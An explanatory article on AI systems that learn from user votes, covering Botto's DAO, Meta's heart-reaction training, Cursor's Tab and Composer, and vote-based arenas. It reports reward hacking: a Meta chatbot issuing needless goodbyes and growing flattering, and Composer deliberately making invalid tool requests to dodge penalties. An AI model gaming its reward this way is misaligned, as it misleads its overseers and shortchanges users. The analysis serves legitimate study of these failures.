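# Feedback loops in AI systems that learn from community votes

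## What does it mean for an AI to learn from community votes?

An AI system learns from community votes when its developers pool simple judgements from its users and use the result to change what the system produces. A *community vote* may be a thumb up or down under a chatbot's answer, an emoji reaction, a helpfulness rating or a choice between two images. Users then vote on the changed system's outputs, and this cycle of outputs, votes and updates is a *feedback loop*.

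Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether antibiotics help against a cold, reads the answer and gives it a thumbs up. The company stores the question, the answer and the vote. After some weeks, its engineers use a great many such records to train a new version of the model that more often gives the kinds of answer people liked. They test the new version and replace the old one with it. The next person who asks about a cold gets an answer from the new model and votes on that answer.

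That last step sets the loop apart from ordinary machine learning. A program that learns to recognise cats from a million labelled photographs does not alter the photographs. In a feedback loop, each version of the system determines which answers people can vote on next. If an update makes blunt answers rare, few people will see them, and the developer will get few votes that could show some users wanted them.

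### What a vote records

| Kind of vote | What it records | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Thumb up or down | Approval or disapproval of one output | The reason, the strength of the feeling, and what the user would have liked instead |
| Emoji reaction | A feeling, such as love or amusement | Whether the feeling concerns the accuracy, the tone or the subject |
| Choice between two outputs | Which of the two the user prefers | By how much, and whether either was any good |
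| Helpfulness rating | A degree of approval | The reason, and how strictly this person rates in general |

A vote doesn't record the reason behind it. If two people give the same answer a thumbs down, one because it gets a date wrong and the other because it runs to six paragraphs, the developer receives two identical records. Reactions are even vaguer, but developers still use them. Meta, for example, has trained a model to predict which chatbot answers will get a Love reaction. Voting is also nearly always optional, so the votes reflect only the views of people who cared enough, or had enough reason, to take part.

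### From votes to a score

To learn from choices between two outputs, a developer needs to turn them into numbers. The usual tool is the *Bradley-Terry model*, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each option a single score, and the gap between two scores fixes the chance that people will choose one over the other:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b)))

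Here a and b are the scores of A and B, and e is a constant, about 2.718. If answer A has a score of 1.5 and answer B has a score of 0.5, the gap is 1. Since e^(−1) is about 0.37, and 1 divided by 1.37 is about 0.73, the formula predicts that A will win 73 votes in 100. A gap of 2 gives 88 in 100, and a gap of zero gives an even split. In practice, the developer works backward from the votes to find the scores that fit them best.

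Two different groups of voters can produce that 73%. In one, everyone leans slightly towards A and picks it about three times in four. In the other, 73 people in a hundred always want A and 27 always want B. The formula assigns the same scores in both cases, so the scores don't show whether the votes for B came from a firm minority or from people wavering at random.

People cannot vote on every answer a model might give, so engineers train a *reward model*, a second neural network that takes a question and an answer and returns a score. They feed it pairs of answers that people have already voted on and adjust its weights (the numbers inside the network that determine its output) until the gaps between its scores fit the voters' choices under the Bradley-Terry formula. If the votes are thumbs up or down, they can instead train it to estimate the chance of a thumbs up directly. Either way,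 the network predicts approval, so accuracy affects its scores only to the extent that voters noticed it and cared about it.

*Preference tuning* trains the main model to give more outputs like those people judged well and fewer like those they judged badly. Typically the model generates several answers to a question, the reward model scores them, and the training raises the probability of the high scorers. (Some methods skip the reward model and train on the pairs directly.) Because a reward model has learned from a limited sample, heavy tuning tends to produce odd answers that score well without being good. *Reward hacking* is raising the measured reward in ways that don't serve its purpose. *Sycophancy*, which means telling users what they want to hear at the cost of truth or their interests, can arise without any such flaw in the reward model, simply because voters like it.

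Developers commonly limit this training with a penalty that grows as the tuned model's answers become less like those of the model they started from. The training maximises the average reward minus β × KL, where the KL divergence is a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another, and β is a number the developer picks. Suppose the starting model gives answers A and B equally often and the reward model, after the 73-to-27 vote above, scores A one point higher than B. With β at 1, the optimum is a model that gives A 73% of the time, the same share as in the vote. With β at 0.5 it gives A 88% of the time, and with β at 0.1 it almost never gives B. Real training only approximates these optima, but a weak penalty still leads the model to give the majority's answer nearly every time. The penalty keeps the model near its starting point whether that point was right or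 wrong.

### What votes can change

Votes do not always change a model's weights. When they do, the effects spread beyond the topics people voted on. For example, votes on cooking questions may change how the model answers tax questions, and nobody can tell from the weights which votes were responsible.

Votes can also guide changes to a single text, such as the standing instructions a chatbot receives before every conversation, or a shared answer that software rewrites as people keep rating it. A text is much easier to supervise, because anyone with access can compare two versions and restore the earlier one.

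A developer may also use votes only to decide which of several finished models to release, without changing weights or text. No model learns from the votes in that case, but there is still a feedback loop, because the public gets the winning model and then votes on what the developer builds next.

Most developers make these changes by collecting votes for a while and retraining on the whole batch, because a single vote is mostly noise, training costs money, and a new model needs testing before release. The delay gives them time to throw out suspicious votes, but it also means that every batch consists of opinions about a model that is about to be replaced.

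### Botto

Botto, an image-making system designed by the German artist Mario Klingemann, runs such a loop in public every week. It sold its first work in October 2021, and Chung and Holland (2026), in *This artist has made millions of dollars. And it’s not even human*, put its sales to date at more than $6 million. Its members form a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), a group that holds money in common and makes decisions by vote, with each member's votes proportional to their holdings of a digital token, here called BOTTO.

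Each week, according to Botto's documentation, an algorithm combines random words and phrases into prompts, appends the theme of the current 13-week period, and sends the prompts to open-source image generators such as Stable Diffusion and Flux.1. These generate as many as 70,000 images a week. (Chung and Holland give that number as a daily figure, but Simon Hudson, who co-leads the project, also gave it as weekly in his interview with Meier in *Inside the BottoDAO*.) A "taste model" then selects 350 of the images for the members to see. It is a reward model that learns from past votes to predict how new images will fare. Its selection deliberately includes images with differing chances of success.

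The taste model matters more than it used to. In 2022, *Botto*, a short workshop paper by Klingemann, Hudson and Epstein, reported that the system produced 4,000 images a week and showed voters 350 of them, or about one in 11. The system now produces 70,000 a week and still shows 350, or one in 200. The taste model discards the rest based on its predictions of how people would vote.

The 350 newcomers join a pool of 1,050. A voter sees two images side by side and picks one or skips the pair. Botto's *Voting Points (VP)* describes how the pairs are chosen. An image's score is the number of separate voters who chose it as a percentage of the times it has appeared, and any image with fewer than ten views counts as 100. The page shows a high-scoring image 80% of the time and a low-scoring one 20% of the time. Images that do well early therefore get more chances to collect votes, which creates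 a smaller loop inside the weekly one. At the end of the week, the winner and the 349 images with the fewest voting points leave the pool.

The votes then retrain two parts of the system, the prompt generator and the taste model. In an example from an introductory article on Botto's website, if a floral image proves a favourite, more floral words go into the next prompts and more floral images get past the taste model. Votes on losing images also count in training. The votes go to the software in a weekly batch after the round closes. Until then, members can change their votes, as MannyBotto explained in *BIP-100*, one of the numbered proposals on which the DAO votes.

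Votes change Botto in each of the ways described above, or in similar ways. They retrain the taste model and alter the text of the prompts, though an algorithm composes thousands of prompts and no one edits them by hand. Votes also determine which image generators stay in use. Each generator's share of the pool rises and falls with the votes for its images, and a generator is removed if its share drops below 5% and doesn't recover. The generators' weights stay as their makers released them.

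During the last 24 hours of a round, members can put extra points behind the leading images. The image with the most points goes to a three-day auction on SuperRare, an online marketplace. Botto's *Project Summary* puts the voters' share of the proceeds at 40%. In the final week of each period, members don't vote, and the software selects the work for sale.

Anyone who logs in gets 100 points a week to vote with. Members get one more point for each token they stake, or lock up for the round, so someone who stakes 100,000 tokens has about as much weight as a thousand people who stake none. At the price Chung and Holland reported in March 2026, those tokens would have cost less than $6,000, ignoring any effect of the purchase on the price. Training gives more weight to the number of people voting than the weekly vote does. In the documentation's example, 500 votes from 500 people outweigh 2,000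 votes from one person. Wealthy members can therefore pick the weekly winner more easily than they can shape later images. The size of this difference depends on Klingemann, the only person who works on the AI code, whose job includes adjusting how the votes count.

Token holdings also determine the weight of members' votes on Botto's rules (Fortune, 2023). *BIP-95* warned that a large enough holder could decide the weekly winner alone, and proposed that no wallet be able to give more than 100,000 points to one work. In May 2026 the proposal was rejected, with 62.2% against and 37.8% in favour (MannyBotto, 2026). The holders whom the cap would have restrained had the most votes on whether to adopt it. In June members approved a softer measure, *BIP-100*, which lets holders lend their points to groups of other voters. In that proposal, MannyBotto conceded that people can buy power in the DAO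 without earning it through reputation.

Few members vote. Chung and Holland counted more than 28,000 members, of whom about 5,000 were active, but Hudson told Meier that only one or two hundred people vote in a typical week. That is under 1% of the membership, and their votes are spread over 1,050 images. *BIP-98* (MannyBotto, 2026), another proposal from May 2026, would cut the pool to 512 so that each image collects more votes and the training data improve, but voters would see less of what Botto makes. About five hours before voting on the proposal closed, 71.9% of the tokens cast were in favour.

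Those who do vote have money at stake. Botto's review of 2025 lists 138.3 ether in rewards to participants, or roughly $395,000 at the exchange rate the review implies. At a conference in Macau, covered in Fortune's *An ‘inverse cyborg’ named Botto is using AI and blockchain technology* (2025), Klingemann asked whether people vote by their own taste or for what they think will sell. The original design used sale proceeds to buy tokens and take them out of circulation, which made the remaining tokens more valuable. Klingemann and colleagues wrote that this gave members an incentive to vote for images that would fetch high prices. The DAO has since changed how it shares out the money, but voters still gain from a good sale. They have also had reason to worry about a failed sale since early 2026, when MannyBotto's *BIP-93* introduced a reserve price of at least one ether, below which a work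 stays unsold.

The training software does not use the sale price or the identity of the winner, but prices can still influence it through the votes. A member who picks what she expects collectors to pay for leaves the same record as one who picks what she likes, so Klingemann's question cannot be answered from the data.

He foresaw that the loop might narrow. In a statement for the *Botto DAO One Year Anniversary Event* (2022), he explained that the taste model also sorts images by originality and mixes likely favourites with images unlike anything the audience has seen, so that Botto would not be "just trying to please". New image generators also add novelty, entering with a guaranteed 15% of the pool, as does a process that since January 2025 has remixed old images, many of which no voter ever saw.

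It is hard to tell whether this is enough. Estorick (2026) looked at the 52 winners of the first year and found that the range of colours narrowed overall and that human figures gave way to other forms. This fits a system settling into its voters' taste, but the analysis cannot separate the effect of retraining from members choosing differently as the year went on. It is also one critic's reading of a small set of winners, in an essay for a book that BottoDAO published.

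By 2026 the software was also taking over some choices that members used to make. Botto's *Creative Reasoning* describes a second way of making images, in use since July 2025, in which language models choose an idea, have an image made, criticise it and rewrite the prompt. They typically repeat this for up to ten images. At first, this process supplied a sixth of the voting pool. The models assess composition, lighting and "Populist Appeal", and compare each image with similar past works and the votes those works received. Votes influence this process through changes to its working instructions, which is closer to revising a text than to retraining a network. In a separate project with images made from code, members could also write comments, and a language model took in reasons that a vote alone doesn't give.

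"Collapse Aesthetics", the theme running in March 2026, was the first that the software picked without a vote. In May, members approved a trial called MannyBotto in *BIP-96*. During the trial, the software picks a work from the week's top 20 and gives reasons, but the work with the most points still goes to auction. Members keep some influence over the software's pick because the taste model that helps make it learned from their votes.

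Botto makes pictures, which can hardly be factually wrong, but using the same voting process in a system that answers questions or gives advice raises three worries. *Popularity drift* is the movement of a system, over successive updates, toward what voters like, whether or not that is accurate or good for them. Manipulation is the deliberate distortion of the pooled result, for instance by *brigading*, in which a group coordinates its votes. *Value capture*, a term from the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, occurs when a narrow group or a simple measure comes to set a system's aims, in place of the richer values its makers intended.

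## How does a vote change what a model says?

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how engineers at Meta used votes to train versions of the Meta AI assistant. The votes were Love reactions, the heart emoji that a user can leave on a reply, and the models were trained to earn more of them. Developers usually pay annotators to judge answers by written guidelines. Han and colleagues doubted that annotators want the same things as the public, so they used the users' own reactions.

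### Choosing the heart

The team compared hearts, thumbs up and thumbs down to find a signal that was plentiful, easy to read as approval and linked to long-term satisfaction. To test the link to satisfaction, they looked at how people used the buttons on their first day and whether they were still active 8 to 14 days later. A rise of ten percentage points in a user's ratio of hearts was associated with 8% higher odds of staying active. The same rise was associated with 5% higher odds for thumbs up and 7% lower odds for thumbs down.

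Odds are the chance of staying divided by the chance of leaving, so if 20 users in 100 would otherwise have stayed, 8% higher odds would raise that to only about 21. The calculation adjusted for how many prompts people sent on the first day and how often they made images. It can't show that hearts, or the replies that received them, caused anyone to return, because people who like the chatbot from the start may both give hearts and return. Han and colleagues admit that the choice of a signal often begins with "vibes" and that they check its quality later, in the models trained on it.

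### Who votes, and when

To leave a heart, a user has to press and hold a reply and then pick the emoji. About 0.1% of the chatbot's replies get one. At that rate, someone who reads 20 replies a day would give a heart about every seven weeks, though a few people may give many while most never give any.

Hearts cluster in conversations about recommendations, in personal writing and in what the paper calls "AI bonding". Users often send them as a friendly way to end a chat. Someone who gets an answer to a tax question may be satisfied and still not think to send a heart.

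In the training data, a reply with a heart counts as 1 and any other reply as 0. A zero therefore usually means that the user did nothing. Replies that offended someone, solved the problem or were never read to the end can all get a 0.

### Predicting a heart

Hearts are so rare that a network could be right 99.9% of the time by never predicting one. Han and colleagues therefore raised the share of replies with hearts to 10% of their one million training examples. Collecting those 100,000 hearts takes about 100 million messages at the natural rate. Each example contained up to ten turns of conversation, the user's latest prompt, the reply and a label showing whether the reply received a heart. They built the reward model, P[Love], from a small version of Meta's Llama 3 language model by replacing its output layer with one that estimates the chance of a heart.

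The Bradley-Terry model needs two answers to the same question, but users give hearts to single replies. If a reply in one conversation gets a heart and a reply in another doesn't, the difference may reflect the users' moods more than the replies. To test how much this matters, the team took a public Anthropic dataset of paired answers, removed one answer from each pair and trained a reward model on the rest. The model was only about 3% less accurate at picking the preferred answer. This is partly reassuring, but someone had deliberately judged every answer in that dataset, whereas nearly all the replies without a heart in Meta's data were never judged.

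Given one reply that had received a heart and one that hadn't, P[Love] scored the first higher about 85% of the time. But it was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones, and Han and colleagues concluded that it would probably help only with tone and style. It also penalised some valid refusals, since people seldom give a refusal a heart. Filtering the training data with a safety classifier barely helped, so the team left most of the data alone and relied on a separate safety reward to correct the bias.

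They then tested P[Love] on ten earlier versions of the chatbot. They averaged each version's scores over the same 10,000 prompts and compared the averages with the change in hearts when Meta had tried that version on real users. The correlation was 0.95, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. Meta can therefore estimate before a release whether a new model will get fewer hearts, and hold it back if so. But nobody had trained those ten versions to score well on P[Love], and a measure that predicts behaviour well in such models can fail once models are trained to raise their scores on it.

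### Three versions of one chatbot

Han and colleagues next used P[Love] in preference tuning, starting from a larger Llama 3 model. The training reinforced the highest-scoring of four answers to each prompt, under a KL penalty. The score combined P[Love] with a helpfulness reward model, trained on annotators' choices between pairs of answers, and a safety reward model, trained on annotators' judgements of harmful answers. They trained three versions that differed only in the weight on Love, with helpfulness weighted at 0.7 and safety at 0.3 in each.

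| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on Love | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Average P[Love] score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Hearts per million prompts, live test | about 1,000 | about 1,097 | about 1,280 |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of acceptable requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
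| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

In the live test, Meta randomly assigned users to one of the versions, and each version received at least a million prompts. Hearts rose by 9.7% with the moderate version and by 28% with the aggressive one. The P[Love] scores had risen by 18% and 33%, so they predicted the direction of the change but overestimated its size. The 9.7% gain is much less certain than the 28% gain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from under 1% to about 19%, and the calculation treats every prompt as independent, although one person may send dozens.

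The change was mostly in tone. Replies became more cheerful and gained exclamation marks, while their length stayed within 2% of the baseline. When a user said thanks, the baseline model wished them a wonderful rest of the day, while a Love-trained version wished them "a blessed day filled with joy, love, and positivity". Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. The aggressive version received about 280 extra hearts per million prompts, but it used the new tone with everyone, including the great majority who never used the emoji.

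The paper reports that helpfulness fell by 4% in the moderate version and 16% in the aggressive one. These percentages are hard to interpret because only the differences between Bradley-Terry scores are meaningful. The aggressive version scored 0.25 below the baseline, which implies that annotators would prefer the baseline's answer about 56 times in 100, compared with about 52 for the moderate version. The average loss is therefore modest, though some replies could still be very bad. Safety violations rose by more than a percentage point in both Love-trained versions. Refusals of acceptable requests fell slightly, which is consistent with the low scores P[Love] gave to refusals of every kind.

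### Why the chatbot kept saying goodbye

The very bad replies were often farewells. In the training data, a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as an average message to get a heart. This is probably because someone who enjoys a conversation says goodbye, gets a goodbye back and leaves a heart on it. The heart is for the whole conversation, but it is recorded on the last message. A reward model trained on such data gives high scores to farewells, and preference tuning then leads the chat model to produce them even when no conversation has taken place.

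Meta picked the heart reaction partly because people who gave hearts tended to come back, but training on it produced a chatbot that cut conversations short. When one user greeted a Love-trained version, it replied that it had been nice chatting. Another user typed gibberish to the aggressive version, which replied with a goodbye turn after turn. Both Love-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Han and colleagues saw repeated goodbyes only in the aggressive version and listed the moderate one as free of visible reward hacking, although its share of replies with "bye" had nearly tripled.

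### Adding scores or setting a floor

An invented example shows how much can hang on a weight. Suppose a careful answer scores 0.80 for helpfulness and 0.20 for approval, and a bubbly one scores 0.75 and 0.50. Helpfulness has a weight of 0.7 and approval has a weight of w:

careful: 0.7 × 0.80 + w × 0.20 = 0.560 + 0.20w

bubbly: 0.7 × 0.75 + w × 0.50 = 0.525 + 0.50w

The careful answer starts 0.035 ahead, but the bubbly one gains 0.30w on it and takes the lead once the weight w passes 0.035 / 0.30, or about 0.12. The careful answer wins by 0.580 to 0.575 when w is 0.1 but loses by 0.675 to 0.620 when w is 0.3. If training reinforces only the best answer in each batch, a lead of 0.005 has the same effect as a lead of 0.5, so a small shift in w can change which answer the model learns from for many prompts at once.

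In Meta's set-up, each reward model had its own set of prompts and scored only the answers to those. The weights determined how much each of the three tasks counted in training. On the Love prompts, there was no helpfulness score to count against a needless goodbye. Only the KL penalty and what the same network was learning on the other prompts could discourage it.

For future work, Han and colleagues propose making helpfulness a constraint instead, so that training would optimize for hearts only among answers that already score high for helpfulness. They expect the helpfulness model to accept a "bye" when the user is plainly leaving and to reject repeated ones.

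A third answer, a warm goodbye, scores 0.30 for helpfulness and 0.95 for approval. In a weighted sum, it beats the other two once w passes 0.7. If helpfulness must reach 0.70, it can't win at any weight. The careful and bubbly answers both meet that minimum, so approval alone decides between them. The bubbly answer wins, even though a weighted sum with w at 0.1 would choose the careful one. A minimum of 0.78 would admit only the careful answer.

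A constraint blocks only the trades that fall below the floor, and someone still has to decide how high the floor should be. It also works only as well as the helpfulness model, which can detect a type of mistake only if the annotators caught examples of it. It looks like the better tool for the goodbye problem, because a needless farewell is easy to recognise as unhelpful, but it would do much less about an answer that is pleasant, plausible and slightly worse.

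### A second team at Meta

Another group at the company went further and kept votes out of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for its own answers. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The group's stated aim was engagement, meaning how many people use the characters and how much. They trained models to predict hearts, thumbs, written feedback and whether the user would reply within ten minutes, but found all of these unsuitable as a direct reward.

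The timing of votes affected what models learned. Users often skipped voting on a clarifying question and then voted on the concrete answer that followed, so a model trained on these votes scored wordy answers above useful questions. Votes also clustered among the thanks and good-nights at the ends of conversations, which favoured flattery. OpenAI had encountered the same fault in ChatGPT with its GPT-4o update of April 2025. The balance of positive and negative votes also differed between types of conversation, for example between romantic role-play and requests for images, so a reward model could do well by recognising the type of conversation and ignoring the quality of the reply.

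The group used two of the signals, the thumb up and the continued conversation, only to help rank candidate answers, while the main reward came from annotators. For each prompt, a model wrote several candidates, and the top-ranked one could become a training example for the next version. A flawed score can do less damage in ranking than in reinforcement learning, because ranking picks from a fixed batch of answers, while reinforcement learning scores the model's new answers at every step and keeps pushing the model toward whatever scores well.

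Annotators' judgements did not solve the problem. For version 12, a reward model fitted to conversations from real users scored the new model's replies higher than the old one's 70.7% of the time, while a second reward model, fitted to internal conversations, did so only 43.7% of the time. When Meta released the version, use per active user fell by 2.9%. Meta now treats an unusually high win rate on the first reward model as a warning and tries to keep it below 65%.

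Version 12 also used far too many emojis. Nie and colleagues removed every emoji from the text before the reward model scored it, so emojis could no longer raise a reply's score. The average still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 emojis per reply over 120 training steps. Language models imitate the earlier turns of a conversation, and earlier versions of the chatbot had written many of those turns in the training prompts. Emoji use therefore passed from one version to the next through the chat logs, without needing votes to sustain it.

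### Accepted code as a vote

The fastest loops that developers have described are in programming tools. Cursor is a code editor that SpaceX bought in August 2026 and renamed Grok Build in November, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026). Its Tab feature predicts the programmer's next edit, and the programmer presses the Tab key to accept. The programmer is trying to write code rather than rate anything, so this is not quite a vote, but the company pools the responses and trains on them. It gets far more responses than Meta gets hearts. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) reports that Tab handles over 400 million requests a day.

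In Jain's simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), or p − 0.25. The model therefore does best by showing a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is more than one in four. The real formula also depends on the size of the edit, among other things.

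The Tab model trained this way made 21% fewer suggestions, but its acceptance rate was 28% higher, so programmers accepted about 1% more suggestions overall. Nearly all of the improvement came from not interrupting them with suggestions that were likely to be wrong. That benefit would hardly have shown up in votes from a thumbs-up button.

Cursor took between an hour and a half and two hours to release each new version of Tab and collect the data for the next step. Speed matters because the training method is mathematically valid only for suggestions made by the current version of the model. Recent data also helped Meta's character team, which raised use per active user by 10.6% by training on prompts from conversations with the latest version rather than older ones.

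By March 2026 Cursor was applying the method to Composer, a model that carries out larger programming tasks. Cursor says in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) that it can release an improved version as often as every five hours, after automated tests for regressions. In a live comparison, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups.

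Composer also learned to exploit flaws in its reward. The engineers had discarded examples in which the model made an invalid request to a tool, such as one for reading files. Composer learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, because it then received no penalty. Later it began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Training had led Composer to ask too many questions, whereas it had led Meta's chatbot to ask fewer, in both cases because of what the reward left out. Cursor's engineers counted invalid requests as failures and changed the reward for edits.

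Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to sustain with real users than in simulation, because people who need working code will complain. They write that a higher reward means a better model if the reward captures what users want, and their argument depends on that condition. Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, so that feedback can't reflect a fault that takes three months to surface.

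A system that counts silence as a vote can also record rejections that users didn't intend. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* documents an open-source copy of Cursor's loop that records a rejection if the user doesn't press Tab within ten seconds, even if the user is still thinking about the suggestion.

Users' written feedback contains more information than a vote. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) extracted complaints from real conversations with chatbots and had a language model sort them. The model judged that only 47.9% would apply to everyone who asked the same question. For example, someone who requests a pasta recipe and then says it should have been vegan has a fair complaint, but another person making the same request may want a recipe with bacon.

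Two models then revised 1,000 faulty answers, with and without being shown the complaint. The larger model fixed the problem in 89% of cases when shown the complaint and 70% when not, and the smaller one in 53% and 26%. These figures are approximate, because another language model judged whether each problem was fixed, and its judgments agreed only weakly with a human check on the real conversations.

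Since 24 April 2026, GitHub's policy has also allowed it to train AI models on data from people with Free, Pro and Pro+ plans for its Copilot assistant unless they opt out, according to The Decoder's *GitHub will use Copilot interaction data to train AI models*. The data GitHub lists include thumbs up and down, and suggestions that users accepted or modified. The policy excludes business customers. GitHub's chief product officer, Mario Rodriguez, says that acceptance rates rose in tests with data from employees of Microsoft, which owns GitHub.

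GitHub releases updates less often than Cursor. It reports several major updates to the Copilot model that predicts a programmer's next edit since that model launched in February 2025. heise online's *Only with opt-out* notes that GitHub also points to similar data terms at Microsoft, Anthropic and JetBrains. Such terms allow a company to train on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes and accepted code, but they don't specify how much weight each gets.

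## Do people vote for accurate answers?

A model can learn to be accurate from votes only if accurate answers usually win. The hope that they do rests on the old idea that a crowd can be right more often than its individual members. The French mathematician Condorcet formalized this idea in 1785 with his jury theorem.

### The case for crowds

Suppose 101 people vote on a question with two possible answers, one of which is right. Each person has a 60% chance of picking the right one, and nobody's mistake makes anyone else's more likely. The majority will then be right about 98% of the time, and a bigger crowd will do better. But if each person has only a 45% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 16% of the time, and adding voters makes a correct majority even less likely.

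The theorem therefore needs competence, meaning that each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and independence, meaning that voters don't err together. A visible vote count can break independence because people copy earlier votes, though chatbots usually don't show users each other's ratings. But even without seeing any votes, people can err together if the same wrong answer sounds right to most of them. In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) argue that the two conditions are in fundamental tension.

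Suppose each voter has a 72% chance of being right on seven out of ten questions and a 32% chance on the other three, where the wrong answer is more convincing. Their average accuracy is still 60%. But a majority of 101 voters gets nearly all of the first group right and nearly all of the second group wrong, so it is right about 70% of the time instead of 98%, and adding more voters wouldn't help.

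Experiments with news offer some evidence that crowds can judge credibility. Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported in 2019 that ordinary Americans can tell credible news sources from less credible ones. Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021) reported in *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* that crowd ratings of publishers correlate very highly with those of professional fact-checkers, although people tend to distrust any publisher they haven't heard of.

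Allen and colleagues then tested people on a harder task, rating single articles. They recruited 1,128 Americans online and showed each one the headlines and opening sentences of 20 articles, drawn from 207 that Facebook's systems had flagged for checking. Three professional fact-checkers researched the same articles in detail, and their ratings had an average correlation of 0.62 with one another. When participants knew the publisher, the average rating from a group of eight, balanced by political party, had a correlation of 0.58 with the fact-checkers' average. With 22 participants, the correlation was 0.66. Given one true article and one that wasn't, a crowd of 26 rated the true one higher 86% of the time.

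This is impressive for people who had read only a headline and a few lines. But the researchers had asked them about accuracy, chosen which articles each person rated, and collected many ratings of every article. A chatbot's answer usually gets at most one vote, from the person who asked the question, and that person isn't asked whether the answer is accurate. Developers pool the votes later, when they fit a reward model or a ranking to votes on thousands of different answers. This averages out random errors, but no number of votes removes a preference that most voters share.

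### Bold text and varied words

Public arenas give some idea of voters' tastes. An arena is a website where people put a question to two anonymous models, read both answers and vote for one. The French government launched one, Compar:IA, in October 2024. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed 137,293 of its French-language votes, leaving out ties. For each vote, they reconstructed the text on the screen when the user voted and measured its formatting, length, vocabulary and sentence structure.

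They then used *style control*, a method that Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, had introduced in 2024 for the best-known arena. It adds a term to the Bradley-Terry formula:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b + g × d)))

As before, a and b are the two models' scores. d is the difference between their two answers in some feature of style, and g is the weight of that feature in voters' choices. Each further feature adds its own g × d. For length, Li and colleagues start from the difference divided by the total, so 20 words against 40 counts as a large gap (0.33) and 500 against 520 as a tiny one (0.02).

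The computer finds the scores and the weights together. Each model's answers vary in length, so the data can show whether a model wins more often when its answer is longer. Suppose model A beats model B 60% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of about 0.41 in their scores. If A's answers are typically longer by one unit and g is 0.3, length accounts for 0.3 of the gap. The remaining 0.11 means that A would win only about 53% of the time if the answers were equally long.

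The table gives the main results for Compar:IA when the formula includes all the measured features at once. Each row compares two answers that differ by one standard deviation, a fairly typical difference. The last column converts the odds into the chance of winning a contest that would otherwise be even.

| Feature | Change in odds of winning | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| More varied vocabulary | +16.8% | 53.9% |
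| More bold text | +11.0% | 52.6% |
| Greater length | +8.3% | 52.0% |
| More headers | +6.8% | 51.6% |
| More emoji | +3.3% | 50.8% |
| More lists | +1.7% (may be chance) | 50.4% |

Vocabulary here means the share of different words within a moving window of about 50 words, a measure that hardly depends on an answer's length. It may partly reflect technical terms, so a high figure isn't proof of good writing. Bold, headers, lists and length tend to occur together, which makes their separate figures less certain. For example, bold's figure was 19.0% when the formula included only the formatting features.

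None of these effects is large. An answer with more bold text than the other wins perhaps 53 comparisons in 100, so most votes depend on other things. But preference tuning can amplify even a small preference.

Bold text also seemed to matter less in longer conversations. It raised the odds of winning by 15.8% when people voted after a single question, but by only 3.1% after two or more. The figure for vocabulary fell only slightly, from 16.2% to 13.7%. Perhaps people rely less on appearance once they have seen more of a model's work. The figures can't confirm this, because users choose whether to continue, and those who do may be asking different kinds of questions.

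### What style control can't settle

Taking style into account moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places in the ranking. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which uses heavy formatting, fell 48 places, while the more concise GPT-5.3 rose 43. Li and colleagues had found similar shifts on the original arena, with GPT-4o-mini dropping below most of the leading models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rising.

The adjusted ranking is not necessarily more accurate than the raw one. Zilinskas and colleagues tested this by comparing their rankings with benchmarks that don't use votes. The broadest, the Epoch Capabilities Index, had scores for 38 of the models. Its correlation with the raw ranking was 0.72, which fell to 0.70 after adjusting for formatting and to 0.64 after adjusting for all the measured features.

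Six narrower benchmarks gave similar results. The ranking adjusted for formatting was slightly further than the raw one from all six, though each difference was small enough to be chance. The fully adjusted ranking was closer than the raw one on only one benchmark, a programming test with ten matching models. The Epoch comparison also leaves out some of the most interesting cases, such as GPT-5.3, which jumps from 47th to first on Compar:IA's live site when a visitor turns style control on.

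The correlation of 0.72 is good news for voting, because it means models with stronger benchmark results usually win more votes. But it doesn't show that voters recognised the correct answers. Models that win more votes also tend to use more formatting, so voters could be choosing some of the better models for how their answers look.

Style control can't resolve this by itself. People might vote for longer answers on medicines because length looks thorough, or because they read both answers closely and saw that the longer one mentions a dangerous interaction that the shorter one leaves out. The votes and lengths could be identical in the two cases, so the formula would give the same g. Subtracting the effect of length would correct a bias in the first case but penalise a better answer in the second.

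Li and colleagues acknowledge the problem. A model that explains its reasoning step by step, for example, may write an answer that is both longer and better. Arena's *sentiment control*, which adds emotional tone to the method, has the same problem because cheerful answers may also be better. To tell whether voters are responding to style or quality, researchers would need to show people the same content with or without bold text, assigned at random. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend such an experiment and suggest that arenas publish both rankings side by side until someone runs it.

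### Citations as decoration

Citations ought to help voters check an answer. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected 12,652 votes in seven weeks on answers from models that search the web. People favoured longer answers and answers with more citations.

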